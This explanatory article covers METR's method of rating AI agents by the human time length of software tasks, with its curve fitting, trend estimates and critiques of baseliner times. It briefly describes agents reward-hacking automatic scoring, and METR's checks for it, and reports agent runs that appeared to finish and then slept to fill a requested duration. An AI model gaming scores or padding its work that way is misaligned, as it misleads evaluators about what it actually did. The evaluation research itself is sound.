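# Measuring AI agents by the length of software tasks, and the problem of expert familiarity

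## What does it mean to measure an AI agent by the length of a task?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal and a code editor. Researchers often rate agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs for the same task. Forecasters project the growth of that length to estimate when AI could take over larger pieces of work. Most of the measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that introduced the method in March 2025.

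One task in METR's collection is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The instructions do not give the conversion rules, so whoever takes the task has to infer them from example files. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that set out METR's method, lists this task at 56 minutes. For most tasks, the figure is the average time of successful attempts by paid professionals. For the rest, METR's researchers estimated it.

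The same list runs from three seconds, for picking the shell script out of four files, to eight hours, for making a program that tests trading strategies run about thirty times faster on a graphics chip. A two-hour task is roughly twice as long as the data conversion and a quarter as long as the graphics-chip job. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR recommends reading "two hours" as what a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in that time. The label doesn't specify how much of that time goes on thinking, typing or looking things up.

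An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human takes, at which researchers predict the agent will succeed at a given rate, such as 50% or 80%. To estimate it, they give the agent many tasks of different lengths, fit a curve to its successes and failures, and find the length at which the curve crosses that rate. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

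Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of roughly 20 to 30 minutes. In a note for METR (2026) on the measure's limits, one of the paper's main authors pointed out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### Low-context and high-context work

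METR specifies a newcomer because its tasks are low-context: a capable person can do them from the written instructions alone. High-context work draws on prior knowledge of the project. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use for a task but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. Their example is a bug in a software package. The programmer who maintains the package may guess the cause from earlier bugs, find the faulty lines quickly because they know the code, and use their knowledge of the organisation's priorities to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair.

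Familiarity is the broader term for what a person or an agent already knows about a system, a tool or a fault before starting. Some of this knowledge is in documents that a newcomer could read, but some is tacit, meaning that people use it in their work but have not written it down and may be unable to state it fully. The maintainer's hunch about where such bugs tend to come from is probably tacit. General software skill differs from familiarity because it carries over to systems the person has never seen.

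METR keeps context low, which puts people and agents on a roughly equal footing because neither has seen the project before. But METR says its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs know far more about it when they start. It therefore warns against taking an eight-hour horizon to mean that an agent can do a professional's ordinary day of work.

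### Why METR proposed the measure

According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, AI models in early 2025 beat experts on most exam-style problems at a fraction of the cost but could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. Existing benchmarks did little to explain this gap between test scores and practical usefulness.

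Part of the trouble was saturation. Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart and have to write a harder one. Scores on the new test can't be converted to scores on the old. METR used two sets of tasks, and neither usefully measures both GPT-2 (released in 2019) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). On very short tasks, none longer than about half a minute, GPT-2 succeeded 40% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet essentially always. On longer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed 58%, while Kwa and colleagues assigned GPT-2 a zero because it could not run in their setup and a far stronger successor had scored zero anyway.

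A percentage score also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability. Imagine a test in which half the questions take a person one minute and the other half take ten hours. An agent that can do everything up to five minutes scores 50%, and so does an agent that can do everything up to five hours. METR notes in a footnote that the percentage of correct answers tracks progress poorly when the questions cluster at a few levels of difficulty, or when some of them are impossible. Some test-writers also discard the questions that current models can answer, which biases any comparison with people. Kwa and colleagues name the question sets HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples.

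Human time offers a way around this, because both a three-second choice and an eight-hour project can be measured in it. By this measure, GPT-2 scores two seconds and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scores about 110 minutes. Fithian (2026) writes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, that the method expresses AI capabilities in "interpretable units". Richard Ngo had earlier proposed describing an AI by the time *t* at which it could outperform most knowledgeable people given that long to do a task. METR credits this idea, called "t-AGI", as close to its own measure.

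There was also an empirical reason for measuring length. Agents seemed to have most of the knowledge and skill needed for single steps, but to fail at carrying out many steps in sequence. Consistent with this, METR reported that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours.

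The measure still has a ceiling, a problem it was meant to solve, because a task suite (the fixed collection of tasks from which researchers calculate a horizon) has a longest task. By March 2026, METR (2026) was reporting that its suite was saturating and that the results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. It also added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. In the rest of the title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT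 Technology Review.

Comparisons across fields are even less reliable. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to the January note for METR. A time horizon therefore means very little unless its field is stated, and the software figures should not be taken to represent work in general.

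### Human time, agent time and unattended running

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though readers often think it means that the agent works for two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents often write in one go what a person would draft and revise, and they need to look up fewer things. The January note for METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate.

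People also confuse the horizon with how long an agent can keep running unattended. An agent may take ten minutes to finish a task that would take a person two hours, or it may run all night and produce nothing useful. Running for a long time on request is a separate ability, which *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tests.

The researchers took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from closed-book science questions to rebuilding a program from scratch, and added an instruction to each to work for a full specified number of minutes or hours. Every agent attempted each task three times, in fresh sessions, with a different requested duration each time. A typical set was 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and requests across the study ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits and kept a timer outside the agent's reach. They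 also ran every task with no requested duration to see how long the agents would work without one.

| Agent | Runs ending within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed the request | Growth in running time when the request grew 16-fold | Median running time with no request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9-fold | 13 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0-fold | 6 minutes |
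| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1-fold | 10 minutes |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over on short requests and stopped early on long ones, except on open-ended work such as optimisation, where there is always more to do. Astra kept much closer to the requested time, but it didn't always work for all of it. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with classifiable transcripts, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept. All 14 came from a group of 49 runs that ended on time on practical tasks, or about 29% of that group. In 74 of the 158 runs, the agent went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

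Extra time did not help much either. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same at both lengths for nearly two thirds of tasks and rose for only about a quarter. On one computer-use task, though, Fable scored 36% when asked for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for an hour.

Each agent attempted each task only once per requested duration, and the three agents come from two companies, so the exact percentages could change. The differences between agents are too large for that to matter much. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko distinguish their subject from METR's, noting that time horizons do not measure an agent's control or awareness of its own running time. So a report that an agent ran for thirty hours is not evidence that it has a thirty-hour time horizon.

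### What counts as one task

Measuring agents by task length requires a rule for what counts as one task. If an agent solves 1,000 mathematics problems in a row, each of which would take a person an hour, METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one problem and finish within an hour. METR treats a search for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way, since many readers could each take a portion. Without such a rule, anyone could lengthen a benchmark's tasks by joining short ones together, and an agent could be assigned a very long time horizon without ever solving a problem that takes a person more than an hour.

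METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. "Trivially" is imprecise, because most large projects can be split to some degree if people coordinate the parts. Work clearly counts as a single task when later steps depend on what happened in earlier ones. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as repeatedly debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

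That example also shows a weakness in the unit. Much of a long debugging session is spent learning about the system, and some people already have that knowledge because they built the system or met the same fault last year. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a time horizon always depends on the skill and context of the people whose times were used to calculate it. But as *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out, the standard calculation gives each task a single human time and treats it as exact. That reanalysis estimates that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

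For the data conversion, a single human completion time is an acceptable simplification, because hardly anyone has seen the example files before and competent programmers start with about the same knowledge. But when the task is to find a fault in a large, old system, one engineer may recognise the cause at once while another, equally able, needs days. The time horizon assumes that a task has one human duration, but the time needed to find such a fault depends mostly on who is looking for it.

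## How is a time horizon calculated, and what trend does it show?

METR calculates a time horizon by using one human duration for each task and measuring how an agent's success rate falls as the durations grow. This method dates from the March 2025 paper. In METR's newest results, from 20 November 2026, leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news outlet The Information).

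### The tasks

METR's first suite had 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97, which take people from a minute to 30 hours. The data conversion is one of them. In another, rated at nine minutes, the agent has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular dynamics simulation.

RE-Bench supplied seven hard problems in machine-learning research engineering, all rated at eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), which are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023, which could do very little that took longer. SWAA tasks make up more than a third of the first suite.

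Kwa and colleagues roughly describe the work that tasks of different lengths involve. A ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step in a real project, such as configuring a common open-source package. The shortest jobs that someone might pay for separately take about an hour, and eight-hour tasks are valuable software projects.

When METR averages people's successful times on a task, it uses the geometric mean, on which one very slow attempt has less effect.

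### Running and scoring the agents

A language model can't do these tasks alone, so METR combines it with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. Researchers first try this combination, called an agent, on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the agent six independent times on each task in the main set (the 2025 paper used about eight runs). Each run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

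METR finds that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Its thousand or so runs would in theory take a day, but the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repair.

Each run is scored automatically as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On HCAST tasks, the pass mark is the target score that the human baseliners also had to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

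An agent can cheat automatic scoring with a reward hack, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR searches for reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and agree on any score changes. The staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens, since running out would make the model look weaker than it is.

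METR then weights the tasks so that a large family of related tasks doesn't dominate the result. HCAST groups its tasks into families, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Each task's weight is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 therefore has a weight of one quarter, which gives the family a total weight of four. A task alone in its family has a weight of one.

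### Fitting the curve

METR now has, for each agent, a list of human times with successes and failures beside them. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. If *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time, the curve has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, using natural logarithms. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, and positive when success is more likely. Each agent has its own fitted values of *a* and *b*. A higher *a* means the agent does better at every length, and *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

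At a 50% success rate the odds are one to one and their logarithm is zero. So *a* = *b* log₂(*t*), and the 50% horizon is

*t*₅₀ = 2^(*a*/*b*)

At 80% the odds are four to one, and the logarithm of four is about 1.386. Putting that on the left-hand side and solving for *t* gives

*t*₈₀ = 2^((*a* − 1.386)/*b*)

Take an invented agent with *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6, and measure time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^(4.2/0.6) = 2⁷ = 128 minutes, a little over two hours. Its 80% horizon is 2^(2.814/0.6), or about 26 minutes. The curve predicts these success rates:

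| Human time for the task | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 3.0 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 32 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | −0.6 | 35% |
| 512 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |

The 80% horizon is so much shorter than the 50% horizon because the curve is shallow. Going from 50% to 80% success requires an increase of 1.386 in log-odds, and halving the task length adds only 0.6. The task must therefore be halved 1.386/0.6 = 2.3 times, which makes it about five times shorter. In general, the ratio between the two horizons is 2^(1.386/*b*) and does not depend on *a*. The four- to sixfold gap in METR's first results corresponds to a *b* between about 0.54 and 0.69. If success fell more sharply with task length, with a *b* of 2, the 80% horizon would be only 1.6 times shorter.

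This also explains why the two horizons can grow at the same pace. If newer models have a higher *a* and roughly the same *b*, both horizons rise by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times of 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%.

The invented agent's 99% horizon would be 38 seconds, but a few broken tasks or a slightly different curve would change that figure a lot. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

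The formula assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian relax this assumption with more flexible curves in their statistical reanalysis. The formula also fixes a task's difficulty in advance. METR adapted its approach from item response theory, a branch of exam statistics in which researchers infer how hard a question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers, but METR uses human time to measure difficulty instead. A task that took people ten minutes remains a ten-minute task even if every agent fails it.

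### The margin of error

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which simulates drawing different samples. In each round, a computer randomly picks task families from the real data, with repeats allowed, then picks tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curves again. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates from 10,000 rounds.

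The intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The intervals also omit uncertainty in the human times, because every round reuses the same times as if they were exact. When ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals widened by 14%.

### The trend as of November 2026

To find the trend, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

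In the current measurement, the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, the exponential trend continues with the much longer tasks that METR added. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is among the models that can finish about a work week of human labour. A work week is around 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, roughly 280 to 690 times the 3.5 to 8.5 minutes that METR measured for the GPT-4 versions of 2023. The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier task suites, so the comparison is approximate.

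A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year. This pace roughly fits an earlier result. METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its results page in December 2025, with a horizon of about five hours. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or just under eleven months at this pace, and the new results came out eleven months later.

The main limitation is that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal reports. METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on them, but there are too few of these tasks to support a trend. The published horizons are also an incomplete record of the best models, because METR has limited capacity and skips some releases. By the summer of 2026, its page listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

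### How the estimate changed

The doubling time was about seven months when METR introduced the measure. Later estimates vary with the tasks and years included.

| Task suite | Models included | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, 170 tasks | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| Version 1.0, 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
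| Version 1.0 | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| Version 1.1, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Version 1.0 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Version 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 suite | Frontier models | About 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the version 1.1 figure since 2023 but longer than the one since 2024, so it is poor evidence that progress sped up during 2026. Newsroom America and Faisal both describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months matches the version 1.1 figure since 2023.

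The first paper already showed signs of a faster recent trend. OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend line by more than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006), and the models from 2024 onwards gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues put little confidence in the recent trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

The researchers also read transcripts of failed runs to see what had improved. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from November 2023, but only two of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Failures from giving up too early rose from eight to 16, though o1 was failing on harder tasks.

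METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks rated at eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions.

METR measured 14 models again after adding tasks. The time horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320. Lower values for old models and higher values for new ones made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, which would mean that part of the apparent speed-up came from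 the choice of tasks.

METR also moved its runs from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, though this mattered less. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria on the old tasks, but on the new suite the horizons barely differed. o3's horizon was 116 minutes under one framework and 119 under the other.

### Running out of long tasks

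On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty in the curve fit that discourages extreme values. Such a penalty has the most influence when the data do little to determine the curve, as when an agent passes nearly every task. The January figures predate the correction.

By 2026, the task suite was close to the limit of what it could measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

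The fit needs tasks on which the agent often fails to locate the point where success drops to 50%. With so few of those left, a model with a 20-hour horizon and one with a 60-hour horizon would produce almost the same results. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already concluded that the suite needed much longer tasks, because most tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less.

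Longer tasks solve that problem but make it less clear what counts as a single task. Cotra points out that several people couldn't usefully split up the debugging of one failing test, but they could divide a month-long software project fairly well. If most month-long projects are made up of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

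### Why the slope is better known than any one horizon

METR is more confident in the doubling time than in the horizon of any particular model. Suppose four successive models have true horizons of one, two, four and eight hours, but METR chose tasks that are unusually easy for AI. The measured horizons might then be two, four, eight and 16 hours. Each is twice the true value, but the horizon still doubles from one model to the next, so the estimated doubling time doesn't change.

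Real errors behave partly like this, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results. The trend also covers a long period, in which the horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes. An error of a factor of two or three at either end therefore changes the slope only modestly. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, including ones that shifted the horizons far more.

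The argument fails when the error differs between short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues found this problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects such as Django. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. For the easiest issues, those estimates were too low compared with the time METR's contractors needed. That made the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too steep, which probably helps explain why the doubling time on this benchmark was about 70 days.

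The same could happen at the long end of METR's own suite, where most of the human times are estimates. Suppose the horizon appears to grow tenfold in a year, but people would need only half the estimated time for the longest tasks. The true growth is then fivefold, and the doubling time is 5.2 months instead of 3.6. The opposite error is also possible. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, the recorded times are too short for a typical professional, and the true growth is faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

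## Whose working time sets the length of a task?

For tasks longer than a minute, most of the human times in METR's first two suites come from contractors who knew the field but had never seen the task. Kwa and colleagues describe these baseliners as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They averaged about five years of relevant experience, with software engineers having somewhat more than the rest, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

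Nathan Witkin's critical article *Against the METR graph* cites further details from the paper that introduced HCAST. METR found the baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 140 baseliners made 563 attempts, about four each. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for quick and successful work that could add $25 to $150 an hour.

Baseliners had the same written instructions, software environment and target score as the agents. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. It recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating and discarded attempts in which they used forbidden AI tools.

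METR set the lengths of the other two sets of tasks differently. On the RE-Bench research problems, people from the same pool had eight hours to get the best score they could, and they could use AI tools. METR used this time limit as the length of all seven tasks. For the SWAA tasks, which are single steps of under a minute, METR timed its own employees in a web app, because its usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to an attempt, far too much for a task that takes two seconds. The clock started after the general instructions and stopped at the answer.

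### What the baseliners knew

METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how baseliners spent their time. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding, a routine way of redirecting network traffic.

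Someone who sets up port forwarding every week would skip that step. So even on tasks that METR designed to need little context, familiarity with ordinary tools probably affects the recorded time noticeably. Some baseliners also received tasks only loosely related to their expertise, according to the HCAST paper as quoted by Witkin. And according to the January note for METR, top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would have been faster than this pool.

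### From several attempts to one length

To set a task's length, METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful ones, which is the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together. Successful attempts of 20, 30 and 90 minutes give a length of about 38 minutes, while their ordinary average is about 47.

METR uses the geometric mean because human times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which taking twice the typical time is about as common as taking half of it. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. Switching to the arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%, according to the January note. In a log-normal distribution, a gap of that size means that about a third of qualified people take less than half or more than twice the typical time.

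Leaving out the failures matters more, because there were so many of them. For the first paper, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, just over half. An appendix gives the total as about 460, which would make the success rate 62%. On the SWAA tasks, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, but METR had already dropped five of its 71 draft SWAA tasks because more than one person failed them.

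Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. First, to use the failures properly, METR would have to estimate for each task how the chance of success rises with the time spent, and it could not collect enough attempts for that. Second, people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI agents. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme also encouraged baseliners to guess quickly or quit so that they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

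Lack of expertise is the questionable item on that list. Excluding a failed attempt for this reason makes sense if METR gave the task to the wrong person, such as a security specialist who got a machine-learning problem. But METR has no fixed standard for who the right person is. The selection therefore happens after the attempt, when people who failed for lack of knowledge drop out of the average and those who succeeded, who evidently knew enough, stay in.

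Suppose four equally able engineers try to set up an encrypted connection between two networks. Two have used the software before and finish in 60 and 90 minutes. The other two have not. One gives up after three hours, and the other runs out of time at eight. METR would record 73 minutes, the geometric mean of the two successful times. The other two engineers would have needed more time than they spent, so the geometric mean for all four would be at least 147 minutes, twice the recorded length. The recorded length is therefore the time for engineers who already know the software, although METR did not set out to recruit such people.

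It is reasonable to exclude people who couldn't do the task. The HCAST paper notes that in real life people mostly attempt work that they and their employers are confident they can do. An employer with a network to connect would look for someone who knows the software, and an agent's broad training may have covered it too. But the rule still includes people who completed the task slowly, whom an employer would probably also have rejected.

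Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the rule tends to make recorded lengths too short, which understates what agents can do. They expect the largest effect on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed, and are less confident in those lengths. If the long tasks are longer than METR recorded, agents may also be improving faster than the chart shows.

METR also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners, using the same method as for an agent. The result was about an hour and a half, shorter than o3's horizon, although METR was paying them for up to eight hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, since many of the failures seemed to result from the pay scheme, and they warn against comparing it directly with a model's horizon. Still, the gap between 1.5 and eight hours shows how much the estimate depends on how failures are treated.

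### Measured and estimated lengths

For some tasks METR has no usable human times, because too few people, or none, succeeded under the official conditions. At least one person had completed each task in the first suite, but many of those attempts were by METR's own staff or followed a different procedure. METR used such attempts, along with the measured lengths of similar tasks, to estimate the missing lengths. In the first suite, 21 tasks had estimated lengths, all of them in HCAST.

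About four people typically attempted each task in version 1.1, but Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate of the length for 29% of the 228 tasks. Estimates were used for 84% of the tasks of eight hours or more, compared with about a fifth of the shorter ones. METR had timed people on six of the 14 long tasks in the first suite, but on only five of the 31 in version 1.1. Cotra gives the guessed lengths of long tasks as one reason why the horizons of the latest models are much noisier than those of 2025. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks while preparing version 1.1.

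The November 2026 suite relies on estimates even more. Faisal reported that most of its human times are estimates, and Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation alongside baselining in an appendix to their update. Cost is probably a large part of the reason. At the HCAST pay rates, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $8,000 to $16,000 before bonuses, and half of them might fail. All the human attempts for the first paper totaled 2,529 hours, enough for four attempts at each of about 16 tasks of that length.

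It is also harder to say whose working time a task's length represents when the length is estimated rather than timed. METR knows who made a timed attempt and what experience they had. An expert's estimate of 40 hours depends on whom the expert has in mind and how well the expert already knows the solution, since someone who knows where the difficulty lies can easily forget how long it takes to find.

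### How much do the errors matter?

ErnestScribbler tested this on METR's data in the reanalysis of 29 November 2026. It accounts for three sources of uncertainty that METR's standard calculation ignores: the small number of attempts per task, the failures that METR leaves out, and the rough estimates for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler then calculated how this uncertainty affects the models' horizons and the doubling time.

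Random errors in task length widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%. Some lengths are too long and others too short, so most of the error cancels out when METR fits a curve through all of them. Kwa and colleagues had done a similar test for the first paper, multiplying every task length by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of human times and repeating this 10,000 times. The January note describes the effect on the results as minimal.

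Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. For the error to be this large, METR's whole pool would have to differ from the people it is supposed to represent by as much as individuals ordinarily differ from each other. That seems unlikely if the pool represents skilled newcomers, but quite plausible if readers take it to represent people who do this work every day.

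Taking the failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks the agents complete turn out to be longer than METR recorded. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that increase corresponds to between one and two months of progress. The bias is real but small compared with the factor of 2.3.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but METR may have given the harder tasks to its stronger baseliners. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias, which might change the doubling time more. Suppose a typical baseliner needs one hour for an easy task and 16 hours for a hard one, while the strongest baseliners work twice as fast. If typical baseliners do the easy task and only the strongest attempt the hard one, METR records lengths of one hour and eight hours. Suppose also that AI agents take 16 months to progress from the easy task to the hard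 one. Measured by the typical baseliner's times, their horizon has doubled four times, or once every four months, but METR's chart shows three doublings, or one every 5.3 months.

To check for this, an analyst would need to know who made each attempt. The analyst could then use people who had done both easy and hard tasks as a common reference to tell whether a task was short or the person was fast.

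METR's rule about failures could create the same pattern even if it assigned tasks at random. Nearly everyone completes the short tasks, but the successes on long tasks come disproportionately from the strongest or best-informed people. ErnestScribbler's results are somewhat reassuring, because including the failures barely changed the doubling time. But a failure after eight hours is weak evidence about a task's length, because we know only that the person would have needed more than eight hours, which could mean ten or a hundred.

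### Witkin's criticism and Kwa's reply

Witkin considers the human times too unreliable for the chart to support any meaningful conclusion. By Witkin's count, METR had around three successful attempts per task, many by the same people, whom it found through its own staff. Witkin argues that such a sample can't represent software engineers in general, let alone the "humans" in METR's public statements.

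Witkin also objects to the hourly pay, because baseliners earned more by taking longer. METR offered bonuses for speed, however. A baseliner who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time that people spent on the task, and the fastest also received the full hourly rate multiplied by that average. At $100 an hour, on a task that averages two hours, a successful baseliner who finishes in two hours earns $300, and one who takes three hours earns $400. The fastest, at an hour and a half, earns $450. Anyone who doesn't expect to be the fastest therefore earns more on the task by slowing down, as Witkin says.

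That changes if the baseliner has other tasks waiting. The same three people earn $150, $133 and $300 per hour of work, so it pays to finish quickly and start the next task. Kwa and colleagues had this incentive in mind when they explained why people guessed or gave up early. Some baseliners may have stretched out the tasks they could do, which would make recorded lengths too long, and abandoned the ones they couldn't, which would tend to make them too short. Neither Witkin nor METR has measured how common these habits were.

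Witkin predicted that confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous, and doubted that anyone could calculate them properly from such a sample. The interval would be wide for a single task with three or four attempts. But judging by ErnestScribbler's 14%, this adds little to the uncertainty in a model's horizon, at least where the errors are random.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's first paper, responded to the paper's critics in general in the January note. Kwa agrees that individual horizons are imprecise and that other reasonable choices about the human times could shift them by more than a quarter, but says that METR made its choices consistently and that the slope matters most. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so Kwa argues that even an error that grows with task length would have little effect on the doubling time.

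Witkin had heard similar arguments from readers and was not persuaded. Very short tasks take everyone about the same time, but a specialist might need one hour for a task that takes a METR baseliner five. If METR timed more specialists, the recorded lengths of the long tasks would fall sharply while those of the short ones would hardly change, and the true growth would be slower than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has the opposite worry, that the recorded lengths of the hard tasks are too short.

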